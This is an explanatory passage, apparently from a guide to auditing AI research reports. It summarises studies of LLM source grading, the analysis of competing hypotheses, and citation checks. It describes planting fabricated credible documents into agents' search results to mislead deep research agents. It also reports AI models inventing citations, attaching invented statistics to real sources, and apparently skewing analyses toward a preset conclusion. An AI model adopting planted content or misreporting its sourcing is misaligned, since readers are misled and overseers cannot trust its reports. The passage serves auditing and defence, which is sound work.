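Grades can have high percentage agreement and still be worthless. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate 128 studies of industrial chemicals on eight kinds of bias, using a different tool with four levels of risk. Two experienced reviewers rated the same studies and then agreed on final ratings. GPT-5-mini matched the final ratings exactly in 64.5 per cent of cases, while the individual reviewers matched them in 87.5 and 91.4 per cent.

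But 924 of the 1,007 final ratings were "low". A program that always wrote "low" would have matched 92 per cent of them, more than any actual rater did. Its kappa would be zero, because always giving the same grade produces no more matches than chance predicts.

Kappa has the opposite weakness. When nearly every source deserves the same grade, a few disagreements are enough to bring it close to zero. The two reviewers gave identical ratings 81 per cent of the time, yet their kappa was only 0.14, even with partial credit for near misses. An auditor should therefore look at both percentage agreement and kappa, and at the full table of who gave which grade. Adam and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini five times on every item, and all five ratings were identical in only 62 per cent of cases. Most changes were between neighbouring levels, such as "low" and "probably low".

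### Correct grades with unsupported reasons

Newer models can agree with people much more closely. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 used RoB 2 to grade 97 trials from a single Cochrane review and reached a kappa of up to 0.81 with the human reviewers. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it is not directly comparable with Rose and colleagues' 0.22.

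The researchers then checked the reasons given for the grades. For each answer, a search program picked out the five passages of the trial report that best matched the model's answer and explanation, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported it. The passages supported only 64 per cent of GPT-5's own answers. The true figure may be higher, because the search could have missed the right passage, or lower, because GPT-5 may be too lenient when judging its own work. Still, a grade can match the experts' while the sentence justifying it has no basis in the source. An auditor who compares only the grades would miss this, so it is worth checking the reasons against a few of the sources.

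Some published work relies on model grades without reporting how well they agree. In the systematic review *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, four AI systems each rated the trials' risk of bias, and one of them then merged the ratings for people to review. The team acknowledges that it calculated no agreement statistic. Without that statistic or the four original sets of ratings, a reader can't tell whether the systems agreed from the start or only appeared to agree after their ratings were merged.

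### Misleading documents and deep research agents

A system could grade sources well and still ignore the grades when it writes. Zhu, Li and colleagues tested how agents handle documents that look credible but are false in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026). They wrote a specific false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. A language model then produced documents supporting each conclusion, in the style of a scientific paper, news article, blog or social media post, and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low authority. The researchers kept 5,933 documents.

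They added these documents to the real search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own; quoting or rebutting it did not count. A language model made this judgment and agreed with human annotators on 99.7 per cent of 300 reports.

Without the false documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one false document available, an average of 54.7 per cent did. Adding more or moving them down the search results made little difference. The next table gives the averages with three false documents.

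| What varied | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Paper from a high-authority institution | 61.0% |
| Paper from a medium-authority institution | 57.7% |
| Paper from a low-authority institution | 46.2% |
| Blog from a high-authority institution | 53.0% |
| News article from a high-authority institution | 44.0% |
| Social media post from a high-authority institution | 37.5% |

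The agents responded to signs of authority, but not nearly enough. A paper from a low-authority institution settled the question in almost half the reports, which would rarely have happened if the agents had properly discounted weak sources. A source's format mattered more than its institution. Blogs misled the agents more often than news articles did, though most people would trust blogs less. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which the researchers tested separately, distinguished more sharply between institutions. It adopted the false conclusion in 54 per cent of reports when the institution's authority was high and 8 per cent when it was low.

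The researchers kept only documents that five models with search access had all classified as misleading. Three of those models also powered the agents, and they accepted a document's conclusion while writing a long report even though they had rejected the document when asked to check it. A model could therefore grade a source accurately in a separate step and then disregard that grade when writing the report.

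Timing also made a large difference. Agents adopted the false documents' conclusion in 40.5 per cent of reports when the documents arrived at the start of the research, and in 85.5 per cent when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Agents that got the documents early had more chances to find something that contradicted them.

Telling the agent to verify its evidence helped somewhat. On DeerFlow, a prompt that demanded primary or independent sources for important claims cut the rate from 60–76 per cent, depending on the model, to 37–57 per cent. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim cut it to 20–58 per cent. Using both worked best for two models but left the third at 62 per cent, which was worse than either measure alone.

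The experiment doesn't show how often agents go wrong on the open web, where a well-made false document on the right question is presumably much rarer. The researchers also didn't ask the agents to write down grades, and an explicit "E5" next to a document might have protected some reports. But a high grade would have done harm. A language model generated the institutions' names, so a grader who gave one an A because it sounded distinguished would have based the grade on an invented name.

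### Tests for an auditor

The most direct test is to regrade a sample of sources blind. The auditor copies the sources without the report's grades or conclusions, and two people grade them separately, using F or 6 where necessary and recording their grades before discussing them. The auditor then calculates how often the two people agree with each other and how often each agrees with the report. If the people match in 55 per cent of cases and the report matches each of them in 50 per cent, the report's grades are about as good as another person's. The report's grades are poor if the people match in 85 per cent of cases and the report still matches each of them in only 50 per cent. Small samples can reveal only large differences. Even with 75 trials, Rose and colleagues could say only that kappa probably lay between 0.07 and 0.36.

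An auditor who can run the system can also test how a source's label affects its grade. The auditor gives the grader the same article under the names of a left-wing and a right-wing outlet, or in English and in translation, several times each. The letter may reasonably change with the outlet's record. If the digit changes while the text and all other evidence stay the same, this suggests that the model is mixing the two scales or is biased towards one side or language.

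Grades that never vary are easy to spot, because the auditor only has to count them. Officers in the 1968 exercise gave B2 74 per cent of the time, which is already suspicious. If each grade were independent, even they would give twenty B2s in a row with a probability of only

$$0.74^{20} \approx 0.002,$$

or about once in 400 attempts. A report with twenty B2s may have drawn on twenty similar sources, but the auditor should ask what a C3 would have looked like. Another warning sign is a list of obscure websites without a single F.

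Finally, the auditor can check whether sources with low grades carry less weight by picking the main judgments in the finished report, finding the sources each one depends on, and comparing their grades with the stated likelihood. Samet's captains gave a C3 report an average 60 per cent chance of being true. If a judgment rests on one C3 source and the finished report calls it "almost certain", which means at least 95 per cent under Directive 203, either the grade had no effect or the finished report omits some evidence. The captains' figures are opinions, not measured accuracy, so the auditor can use them to detect only large mismatches like this one.

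With access to the system, the auditor can also pick a source that a judgment depends on, change its grade from B2 to E5, and rerun only the writing step. If four other good sources support the same judgment, it should survive the change, and the auditor will learn nothing about whether the system uses its grades. The auditor can use the run log to choose a source, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest starting with those that arrived shortly before the agent began to write.

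## Experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses

An auditor can confirm that a system carried out every step of ACH and still not know whether those steps made its conclusion more likely to be right. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, treats meeting tradecraft standards and being accurate as separate tests of an analysis. Heuer, in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls the technique "a surprisingly effective, proven process", and an early comparison seemed to support him. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found in 2000 that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Later experiments have mostly found little or no advantage.

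### Fifty British analysts and four invented tribes

The most detailed experiment took place at a UK intelligence organisation. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly split 50 working analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience, into two groups of 25. One group had half a day's training in ACH and then had to use it. The other had no such training and could work however they liked.

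Participants had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each trait was in each tribe, and could assume all the information was true. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he was a Conda, 31 per cent a Dengo, 15 per cent a Bango and 8 per cent an Acanda.

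| What the analysts did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Drew a matrix | 25 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Chose a tribe by contradicting evidence alone | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
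| Reached the conclusion their own working implied | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some totals for the untrained group are lower because the researchers couldn't classify everyone's notes.

The two groups were about equally accurate, at 36 and 33 per cent, and guessing would have given 25 per cent. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm. A rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of ACH runs from 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better. The researchers would have needed about 370 analysts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 35 to 45 per cent.

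The results show more clearly that most people trained in ACH did not fully follow it. Everyone in the ACH group drew a matrix, but 19 of the 25 added up supporting evidence as well as contradictions, contrary to Heuer's fifth step. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Also, 14 untrained analysts drew a matrix in the same layout as Heuer's. A matrix is therefore poor evidence that its author followed ACH, even when the author is a person just trained in it.

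The population shares also mattered a great deal. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows how strongly the 12 facts alone support it. The Acanda make up 5 per cent of the population and the Conda 30 per cent, so

$$\frac{8}{5} = 1.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{46}{30} \approx 1.5.$$

The facts support the Conda and the Acanda about equally, and the Conda are the better answer only because there are six times as many of them. ACH has no step for using each tribe's share of the population, so an analyst could have followed it perfectly and still picked the Acanda. The task is arguably still fair, because real hypotheses also differ in how common they are, and a method that ignores this will tend to overrate exotic explanations. About half of the untrained group used the shares, but the group was no more accurate, so using them wasn't enough by itself.

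After the task, the analysts filled in a questionnaire, giving a probability for each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100 per cent, but their sum averaged 154 per cent in the untrained group and 177 per cent in the ACH group. The average error per tribe was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would have been off by 33 points.

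ACH training did make analysts much better at rating how useful each fact was. The average correlation between their ratings and the facts' real value was 0.68, against 0.17 in the untrained group. But trained analysts who rated the facts well were no more accurate about the tribes than those who rated them badly, whereas in the untrained group, better raters did tend to be more accurate. One possible explanation is that working across the rows teaches analysts which evidence matters, but counting contradictions down the columns then discards much of that information.

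Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent helped more than the technique did. After the researchers made this correction, the average error was 35 per cent lower and the gap between the groups had nearly vanished. An auditor can make the same correction to any report that gives probabilities for a full set of mutually exclusive hypotheses.

### Experiments with other people and tasks

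Martha Whitesmith ran a more realistic experiment in 2016, using a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons that had supported the 2003 invasion. One group used the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff, and she compared it with people who did not use ACH. Participants started with equal odds on two hypotheses. ACH made no statistically significant difference to how many people showed confirmation bias or signs that the order of the information had swayed them, but the groups were fairly small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

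The possibility that somebody was lying had the most effect on participants' views of credibility. Participants rated credibility, but the Cabinet Office's version of ACH scores only diagnostic value, so their ratings did not enter the final scores. An AI system that copied this version could grade every source carefully and then produce a matrix in which the grades had no effect.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH by asking 227 people to give probabilities for two hypotheses when the sources varied in reliability and the information in credibility. People who used ACH did no better than people who used no technique.

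In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021) gave 191 law students a criminal case with one main suspect. Some students first read about ACH, and the others read general information about biases. Each student could then ask 6 of 24 questions. Twelve of the 24 would bring out incriminating information, and the other twelve exonerating information. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions and gave exonerating evidence more weight. Because neither group was biased towards guilt, the experiment can't show whether ACH reduces such a bias. The ACH group also didn't apply the technique properly, and only about a third of them reported using the matrix.

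In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues tested ACH on a longer task in which the evidence first favoured one hypothesis and later shifted. According to Dhami and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. This is the most encouraging of these later results but also one of the least certain, with only 24 participants. ACH did not seem to make them more willing to switch hypotheses.

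In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, Wilcox and Mandel (2024) found six experiments on ACH, described in seven articles. They concluded that the technique as a whole has little or no benefit for judgment and may harm it, although parts of it might help, and they advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel had co-written several of the articles, so the review is not an independent check on his experiments. But Maegherman's team and Whitesmith worked separately from him and also found no benefit.

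### Problems with counting contradictions

The main theoretical objection to ACH is to its scoring rule. In a common version, the analyst scores each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) but adds up only the negative scores. The next table shows how this can go wrong. Each probability in brackets is an invented figure for the chance of seeing that item of evidence if the hypothesis is true.

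| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | +2 (0.9) | 0 (0.5) |
| Item 2 | +2 (0.9) | 0 (0.5) |
| Item 3 | +2 (0.9) | +1 (0.7) |
| Item 4 | +2 (0.9) | 0 (0.5) |
| Item 5 | −2 (0.1) | −1 (0.3) |
| Sum of negative scores | −2 | −1 |
| Product of probabilities | 0.066 | 0.026 |

ACH favours B because B's total is closer to zero. But if the two hypotheses start out equally likely and the items are independent, A is more probable, at 71 per cent to 29. The first four items all favour A, but the rule does not count them.

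Heuer ignores support because most evidence fits several hypotheses. That justifies discounting evidence that fits all of them equally, but not items 1 to 4, which fit A considerably better than B. Critics trace Heuer's rule to a misuse of the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but very few single reports could refute "this country is developing a nuclear weapon".

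The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the evidence. In the earlier example of the ship that went silent, a secret transfer and a broken transmitter tied with one contradiction each. If the analyst splits the workshop's bill into two rows, one for the new transmitter and one for labour, the secret transfer has two contradictions and loses. Splitting the satellite images into two rows by date makes the broken transmitter lose instead. An analyst who works with probabilities can also count the same fact twice, but can avoid this by judging each row in light of the earlier ones. Once they know that the workshop fitted a transmitter, a charge for labour is almost certain under every hypothesis, so the second row changes almost nothing.

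Analysts can agree about the evidence and still get opposite results. Suppose three analysts agree that five items mildly contradict A, for a total of −5, and that three items contradict B somewhat more strongly. The first analyst scores those three items −2 each, which gives B a total of −6, so A wins. The second scores two of them −2 and the other −1, and the hypotheses tie. The third scores all three −1, and B wins. ACH does not define when an item should score −1 and when it should score −2. A language model's scores for the same evidence could easily differ by that much between two runs.

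Dhami and colleagues think that most of their trained analysts improved on ACH by counting supporting evidence as well. On that view, an auditor who marked an AI report down for doing the same would be enforcing a weaker rule. The report is still at fault if it claims to have followed Heuer's rule when it didn't.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of ACH can reply that the experiments tested half a day's training rather than the technique. If only 5 of 25 people followed the central step, the results show little about what happens when everyone follows it. This reply has some force for AI systems, because ordinary software can do the counting and prevent the analysis from continuing until every cell is full. But software that applies the rule exactly will also reproduce the rule's flaws.

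The tasks were also much neater than real intelligence work. Analysts had only 12 clear and accurate facts, which people can keep in view without much help, while the US government's handbook recommends ACH for large amounts of data. The results therefore don't quite support Dhami and colleagues' argument that if ACH doesn't help with facts like these, there is no reason to expect it to help with messy ones. The researchers also gave the analysts all four hypotheses, so the experiment couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed. An earlier study of 27 junior engineers, which Dhami and colleagues also discuss, did look at this and found that ACH gave no consistent advantage in the number of hypotheses generated. However, its control groups used techniques designed for other purposes, and some people in those groups may already have known ACH.

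Heuer also recommended ACH for group work, where colleagues can use the matrix to see exactly which cell they disagree about. There is little evidence on how well ACH works for groups. In one experiment, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH and still showed confirmation bias. The bias might have been worse without ACH, but no group worked without it.

The best argument for ACH in an audit is that the matrix lists the analyst's judgments one at a time, so a reviewer can challenge each of them. Dhami and colleagues doubt this benefit, because their ACH group was less consistent than the untrained group, and inconsistent work makes it hard to find the source of an error. But the matrices let them see that nine conclusions didn't match the analysis behind them. So a matrix can be worth requesting even if filling it in doesn't improve accuracy. It is useful to a reviewer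 only if it records judgments the analyst actually made, and it is uncertain whether a language model's matrix does.

### Tests with language models

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark that compares models using structured techniques with the same models answering directly. The benchmark has 988 cases from six fields, including accident investigation, financial analysis and biomedical science. The researchers built each case from a finished expert document by removing the conclusions and keeping the facts. A model had to propose hypotheses worth investigating and, for each one, give evidence or a way to test it.

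Fifteen models worked through the cases in two ways. They first wrote hypotheses in a single pass. In the other method, they could choose from 12 analytic skills and apply them in sequence, passing notes from one to the next. The researchers adapted these skills, which included ACH, from a handbook that Heuer co-wrote. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into chess-style ratings. The resulting ranking of the models matched one by human experts closely overall, but much less closely in biomedical science.

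The skills helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two strongest, lost almost 60. That is a large loss, given that only 23 points separated the top three models when they answered directly. But weak models did not generally gain more than strong ones, since across all the models the change had almost no relationship to the original rating.

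These results can't show what ACH itself contributed, because the models chose among 12 skills and often combined them. The benchmark rates the quality of a set of hypotheses, not whether the model picks the right one. In the fields where models could offer several hypotheses, breadth counted towards the rating. ACH is supposed to eliminate hypotheses, so it could lower a model's rating here and still improve its final judgment. The researchers did observe a failure they call "candidate compression", in which the skills apparently left the model with too narrow a set of hypotheses. This would be a fault in an intelligence report if the correct explanation was among those lost.

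*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested models on three exercises used to train intelligence analysts, each with between 41 and 111 short reports and a hidden plot. The study added a memory that grouped related reports into trees and tracked possible explanations, but it did not use ACH matrices. On the smallest exercise, the models' score for picking out relevant reports rose from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But their accounts of the plot remained superficial. Today's models are far more capable than those tested, which date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the pattern resembles the result with the British analysts, who judged the evidence better but did not reach better answers.

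A more direct test would give one model several hundred cases with known answers and compare a plain prompt with one that requires ACH. It should also include a third prompt that asks for an equally long analysis without a matrix, because an improvement with ACH might come from the extra reasoning rather than the matrix.

### Signs of a matrix written to fit the conclusion

A model that chooses its answer first can skew the matrix toward that answer in several ways, most of which leave traces a reader can look for.

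The easiest way to skew the matrix is to leave out the strongest competitor. If the matrix in the ship example omits the broken transmitter and keeps only the pirates as an alternative, the probability of the secret transfer rises from 53 to 96 per cent, even though no score changes. Adding unlikely explanations, such as a solar storm and a mutiny, could hide the gap by making the list look longer. An auditor can check for this by asking someone who knows shipping to write down the most likely explanations before seeing the report. If an obvious one is missing, the report should give the evidence that ruled it out.

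A winner with no contradicting evidence is also suspicious, because even a true hypothesis rarely fits everything. The tribes in Dhami and colleagues' experiment show why. For ten of the 12 traits, most Acanda are alike. On two of these traits 90 per cent of the tribe share the typical value, and on the other eight 75 per cent do. If the traits are independent, the chance that a real member of the tribe is typical in all ten ways is

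$$0.9^2 \times 0.75^8 \approx 8\%.$$

The average member is untypical in about two of them. A matrix with ten varied items and no mark against the winning hypothesis would therefore be unusual even if that hypothesis were correct. The absence of such marks is less suspicious if the matrix has only two or three rows, or if the evidence is close to conclusive, such as a confession with matching bank records.

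The system may have found contradictions and then removed them. Heuer's fourth step sets aside rows with no diagnostic value, but a system can also use it to remove rows that contradict its conclusion. Removing the workshop's bill for a new transmitter raises the figure for the secret transfer from 53 to 83 per cent. The finished matrix does not show the removal, so the auditor has to look for the missing evidence in the search notes, the run log or the list of removed rows, if the system kept one.

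Some scores don't follow from the text they cite. For example, the system might score the owner's statement about a fault as inconsistent with a secret transfer, even though a smuggler would probably blame a fault too. To check for such errors, the auditor can run a blind test like the one for source grades, asking a second person how likely each quoted passage would be under each hypothesis. Scattered disagreements may only reflect the vague scale. But if the system's scores favour the same hypothesis in nearly all the disagreements, the system was probably biased towards it, though one misunderstood source behind several rows can have the same effect.

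None of these signs proves that the conclusion came first, since a careless analyst who began with an open mind could leave any of them. If the auditor can run the system, a better test is to give it the same evidence without the draft conclusion and ask for only the matrix, repeating this several times. If the published matrix favours a secret transfer but eight of ten new ones favour a broken transmitter, the published matrix is an unusual result for that system, and the auditor should compare it with the new ones to find which cells account for the difference.

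## Large-scale checks of citations in AI reports

Each row of a matrix depends on a content claim, such as "the owner blamed a fault", and AI reports usually cite a source for such claims. Outsiders can check these citations without a run log or access to the system, so researchers have checked thousands of them. A citation can fail in five ways.

| Question | Example of a failure | What the check takes |
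|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | No port authority ever published the bulletin | A search of catalogues and web archives |
| Does the link open? | The bulletin existed, but its site has removed it | A click |
| Is the source relevant? | The bulletin is about harbour fees | A quick look |
| Does it support the claim? | The bulletin says the ship left on 5 May, not 3 May | Reading the passage |
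| Was support missing where it was needed? | "The cargo was missile parts" has no citation | Reading the uncited sentences too |

A neat citation is weak evidence that the claim came from the source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment by van Dort and Heuss on a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model's decision to cite a passage is separable from whether the statement came from that passage.

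### Invented and dead links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the web addresses in AI answers work. Software requested each address and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy showed that the address was once real but had stopped working. The researchers counted failed addresses with no saved copy as invented.

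This test covered ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. Between 5 and 18 per cent of each system's cited web addresses failed, and between 3 and 13 per cent were invented. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the results show that a dead link means different things in different systems. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, while every dead link from four OpenAI models with ordinary web search counted as invented.

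The paper gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but the ten systems in its results account for only 23,269. It reports that deep research agents invented 10.7 per cent of their addresses and models with ordinary search 4.8 per cent. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 per cent, a lower rate than six of the eight search models. The paper calls its rates lower bounds, but they could also be too high, because it counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. Intelligence reports often cite obscure local pages, which an archive is most likely to miss.

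Rao and colleagues released their test as a tool called urlhealth and had three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, use it to check and correct the addresses in their answers. The share of dead links fell from 5–16 per cent to below 1 per cent. The paper's figures after the repair conflict for two of the models. For GPT-5.1, it reports 0.6 per cent dead links but 1.8 per cent invented ones, although every invented link is also dead. The improvement is large with either figure. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. Software that removes dead links would be more dependable than a model that has to act on a warning. Neither method would stop a model from replacing a dead link with a working link to an unrelated page.

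### Tools for references without links

Reports often cite books and papers without a web address. *CiteCheck* (2026) presents a tool that searches scholarly databases for each reference, then uses a language model to judge whether the publication it finds matches the title, authors and other details. *CiteAnchor* (2026) is a more recent tool that detects invented references and resolves them. Many such tools are closed to outside inspection, so *CiteAudit* (2026) provides an open benchmark for comparing them.

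A failed match does not prove that a reference is invented. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 papers without searching. They counted a reference as verified if a database held a record with almost the same title, similar authors and the same first author's surname. The share verified was 78 per cent at low reasoning effort and 85 per cent at high effort. A further 8 or 9 per cent were possible matches. The rest had no acceptable match, but Mobini and colleagues point out that this could also happen with a real publication. The databases cover scholarly work, so the absence of a ministry's press release from them is very little evidence that it was invented.

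An agent can also pick up invented references from real papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found fabricated references in one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

A real reference can also be useless. *BizSage* (2026) checked the citations in 20 literature surveys by each of several research agents. One agent, InternAgent-1.5, had only five invented references, but about 40 per cent of its real ones came from unrelated fields, which a tool that checks only whether references exist would have missed.

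### Working links and unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions and write cited reports. A program that didn't use a language model split each report into sentences and paired them with their citations. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. If a passage read "The ship left on 3 May. It carried grain. Its owner is Greek" and ended with one citation, all three sentences would be checked against that source. Many writers use citations this way, but if the model meant to cite only the last sentence, the first two would be unfairly checked against a source that wasn't meant to support them.

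The researchers then fetched each page, and a language model judged whether it was relevant and whether it supported the sentence. A sentence failed the support test if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left it uncertain. People reviewed 50 to 100 of these judgments. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Link opens | Source is relevant | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
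| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159 checks, but more than half of its citations did not support the claims they were attached to. A reader who finds that the links open pages on the right subject has therefore learned very little about whether those pages support the claims.

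The last column, which the paper calls "factual accuracy", measures whether the cited source supports the sentence. A sentence that repeats an error in its source therefore passes, while a true sentence fails if it cites the wrong source. The headline range of 39 to 77 per cent covers only the 11 closed models. Including the three open models widens it to 24 to 77 per cent.

The sample also seems smaller than the 130 research questions the paper describes. The paper reports how often each model produced a report with valid citations, and two of these success rates are 83.3 and 96.7 per cent. No whole number out of 130 gives either figure, but 25 and 29 out of 30 do, and all 14 rates fit 30 questions or a multiple of 30.

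### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The next table gives the share of claims that the cited source supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
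| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

According to the abstract, accuracy "drops by approximately 42%". This figure is the average of a 62-percentage-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude. Relative to each model's starting accuracy, the falls are 79 and 28 per cent. Links kept working and sources stayed relevant throughout, so checking either would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

The researchers think that the models had too much information to keep straight. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. A model limited to two tool calls probably writes a short report with simple claims, so the claims may have become harder to support as the limit rose. GPT-5.4's results also don't fit the main test well. It scored 47.7 per cent in that test, better than it did here at any limit of ten or more calls, although the paper says that frontier models made between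 73 and 211 calls in the main test. The paper does not give the number of citations behind each row, and Claude's scores at ten calls would be consistent with as few as 39 citations. The direction of the trend is more believable than its size. Still, readers have no reason to trust a report's citations more because it claims to be based on 150 searches.

### A small matrix of citations and support

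*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, compares every statement in an answer with every source the answer lists, including sources the statement doesn't cite. This produces two matrices, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. The invented example below combines the two matrices for four statements about the ship that went silent.

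| Statement | Newspaper | Satellite company | Owner's letter | Shipping blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transmitter was off for six days | Cited, supports | | Supports | Supports |
| The ship rode higher afterwards | Cited | Supports | | |
| The owner blamed a fault | Supports | | Cited, supports | |
| The cargo was missile parts | | Cited | | |

Let $C$ be the citation matrix and $S$ the support matrix, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

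$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}} = \frac{2}{4}, \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum S_{ij}} = \frac{2}{6}.$$

Half the citations are accurate, and the answer cites a third of the support available to it. A quarter of the relevant statements have no support in any listed source, and the answer leaves a quarter of the sources uncited. The second and fourth statements both have bad citations. An editor could repair the second by citing the satellite company, but no listed source supports the fourth, the claim about missile parts, so any conclusion that depends on it is in doubt.

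A fifth measure, source necessity, is the share of listed sources needed to support every statement that has support. In this example, the newspaper and the satellite company are enough, so source necessity is two in four. The paper calculates it with an algorithm for a related problem, minimum vertex cover, which gives three sources here instead of two. The published necessity figures may be too high as a result.

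The remaining three measures concern the answer's text. One is the share of statements relevant to the question. The other two, which apply only to debate questions, are whether the answer gives just one side and whether it does so with the highest confidence.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. Their results for Copilot's deep research mode show that checking only whether citations are accurate can miss unsupported statements. Of its citations, 62 per cent were accurate, but 90 per cent of its relevant statements were not supported by any listed source. In most of the deep research modes, more than half of the answers to debate questions gave only one side. GPT-5's deep research agent could argue either side of the same debate, depending on how the question was framed. If a report claims to have weighed alternatives, an auditor could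 ask the system the same question again, framed to favour the opposite side.

For three of the seven systems in the deep research table, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100 per cent (87.5 and 12.5 for GPT-5's agent, for example). The definitions do not explain this, because the first is a share of all statements and the second a share of relevant ones. The researchers may have calculated one figure from the other by mistake, which puts the best result in the study in doubt. They also give Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 per cent in the text and 50.3 in the table.

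### Support missing where it was needed

Checks that start from a report's citations can miss sentences that have none. To find these, a checker must first decide which sentences need support. The instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) require a citation for concrete facts, numbers and comparisons, but not for a summary of claims that already have citations. That rule is sensible for most writing, but the key judgments in an intelligence report are often such summaries, and the rule would exempt them.

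In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source systems on 20 research tasks and measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing support that their citations support. Recall was 59 per cent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 29 per cent for MS-Agent and 7 per cent for TrajectoryKit. They also used the run logs to discard any cited URL that the system had never retrieved.

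They then traced each failure back through the agents that handled the information. In TrajectoryKit, 95 per cent of the errors were statements that the agent's own material did not support, and the main agent often attached an invented statistic to a real source. In MS-Agent, only about 11 per cent were of this kind. Most of the others were lost or faulty citations, including some that pointed to another agent's notes instead of a source. Low recall can therefore mean that a report's statements are invented or badly cited, and an auditor has to find out which.

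A report can be correct without citing any sources. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls on a question about leasing law. Its answer met every content criterion but failed the source check because it cited no legal authority.

### A system that said it had verified everything

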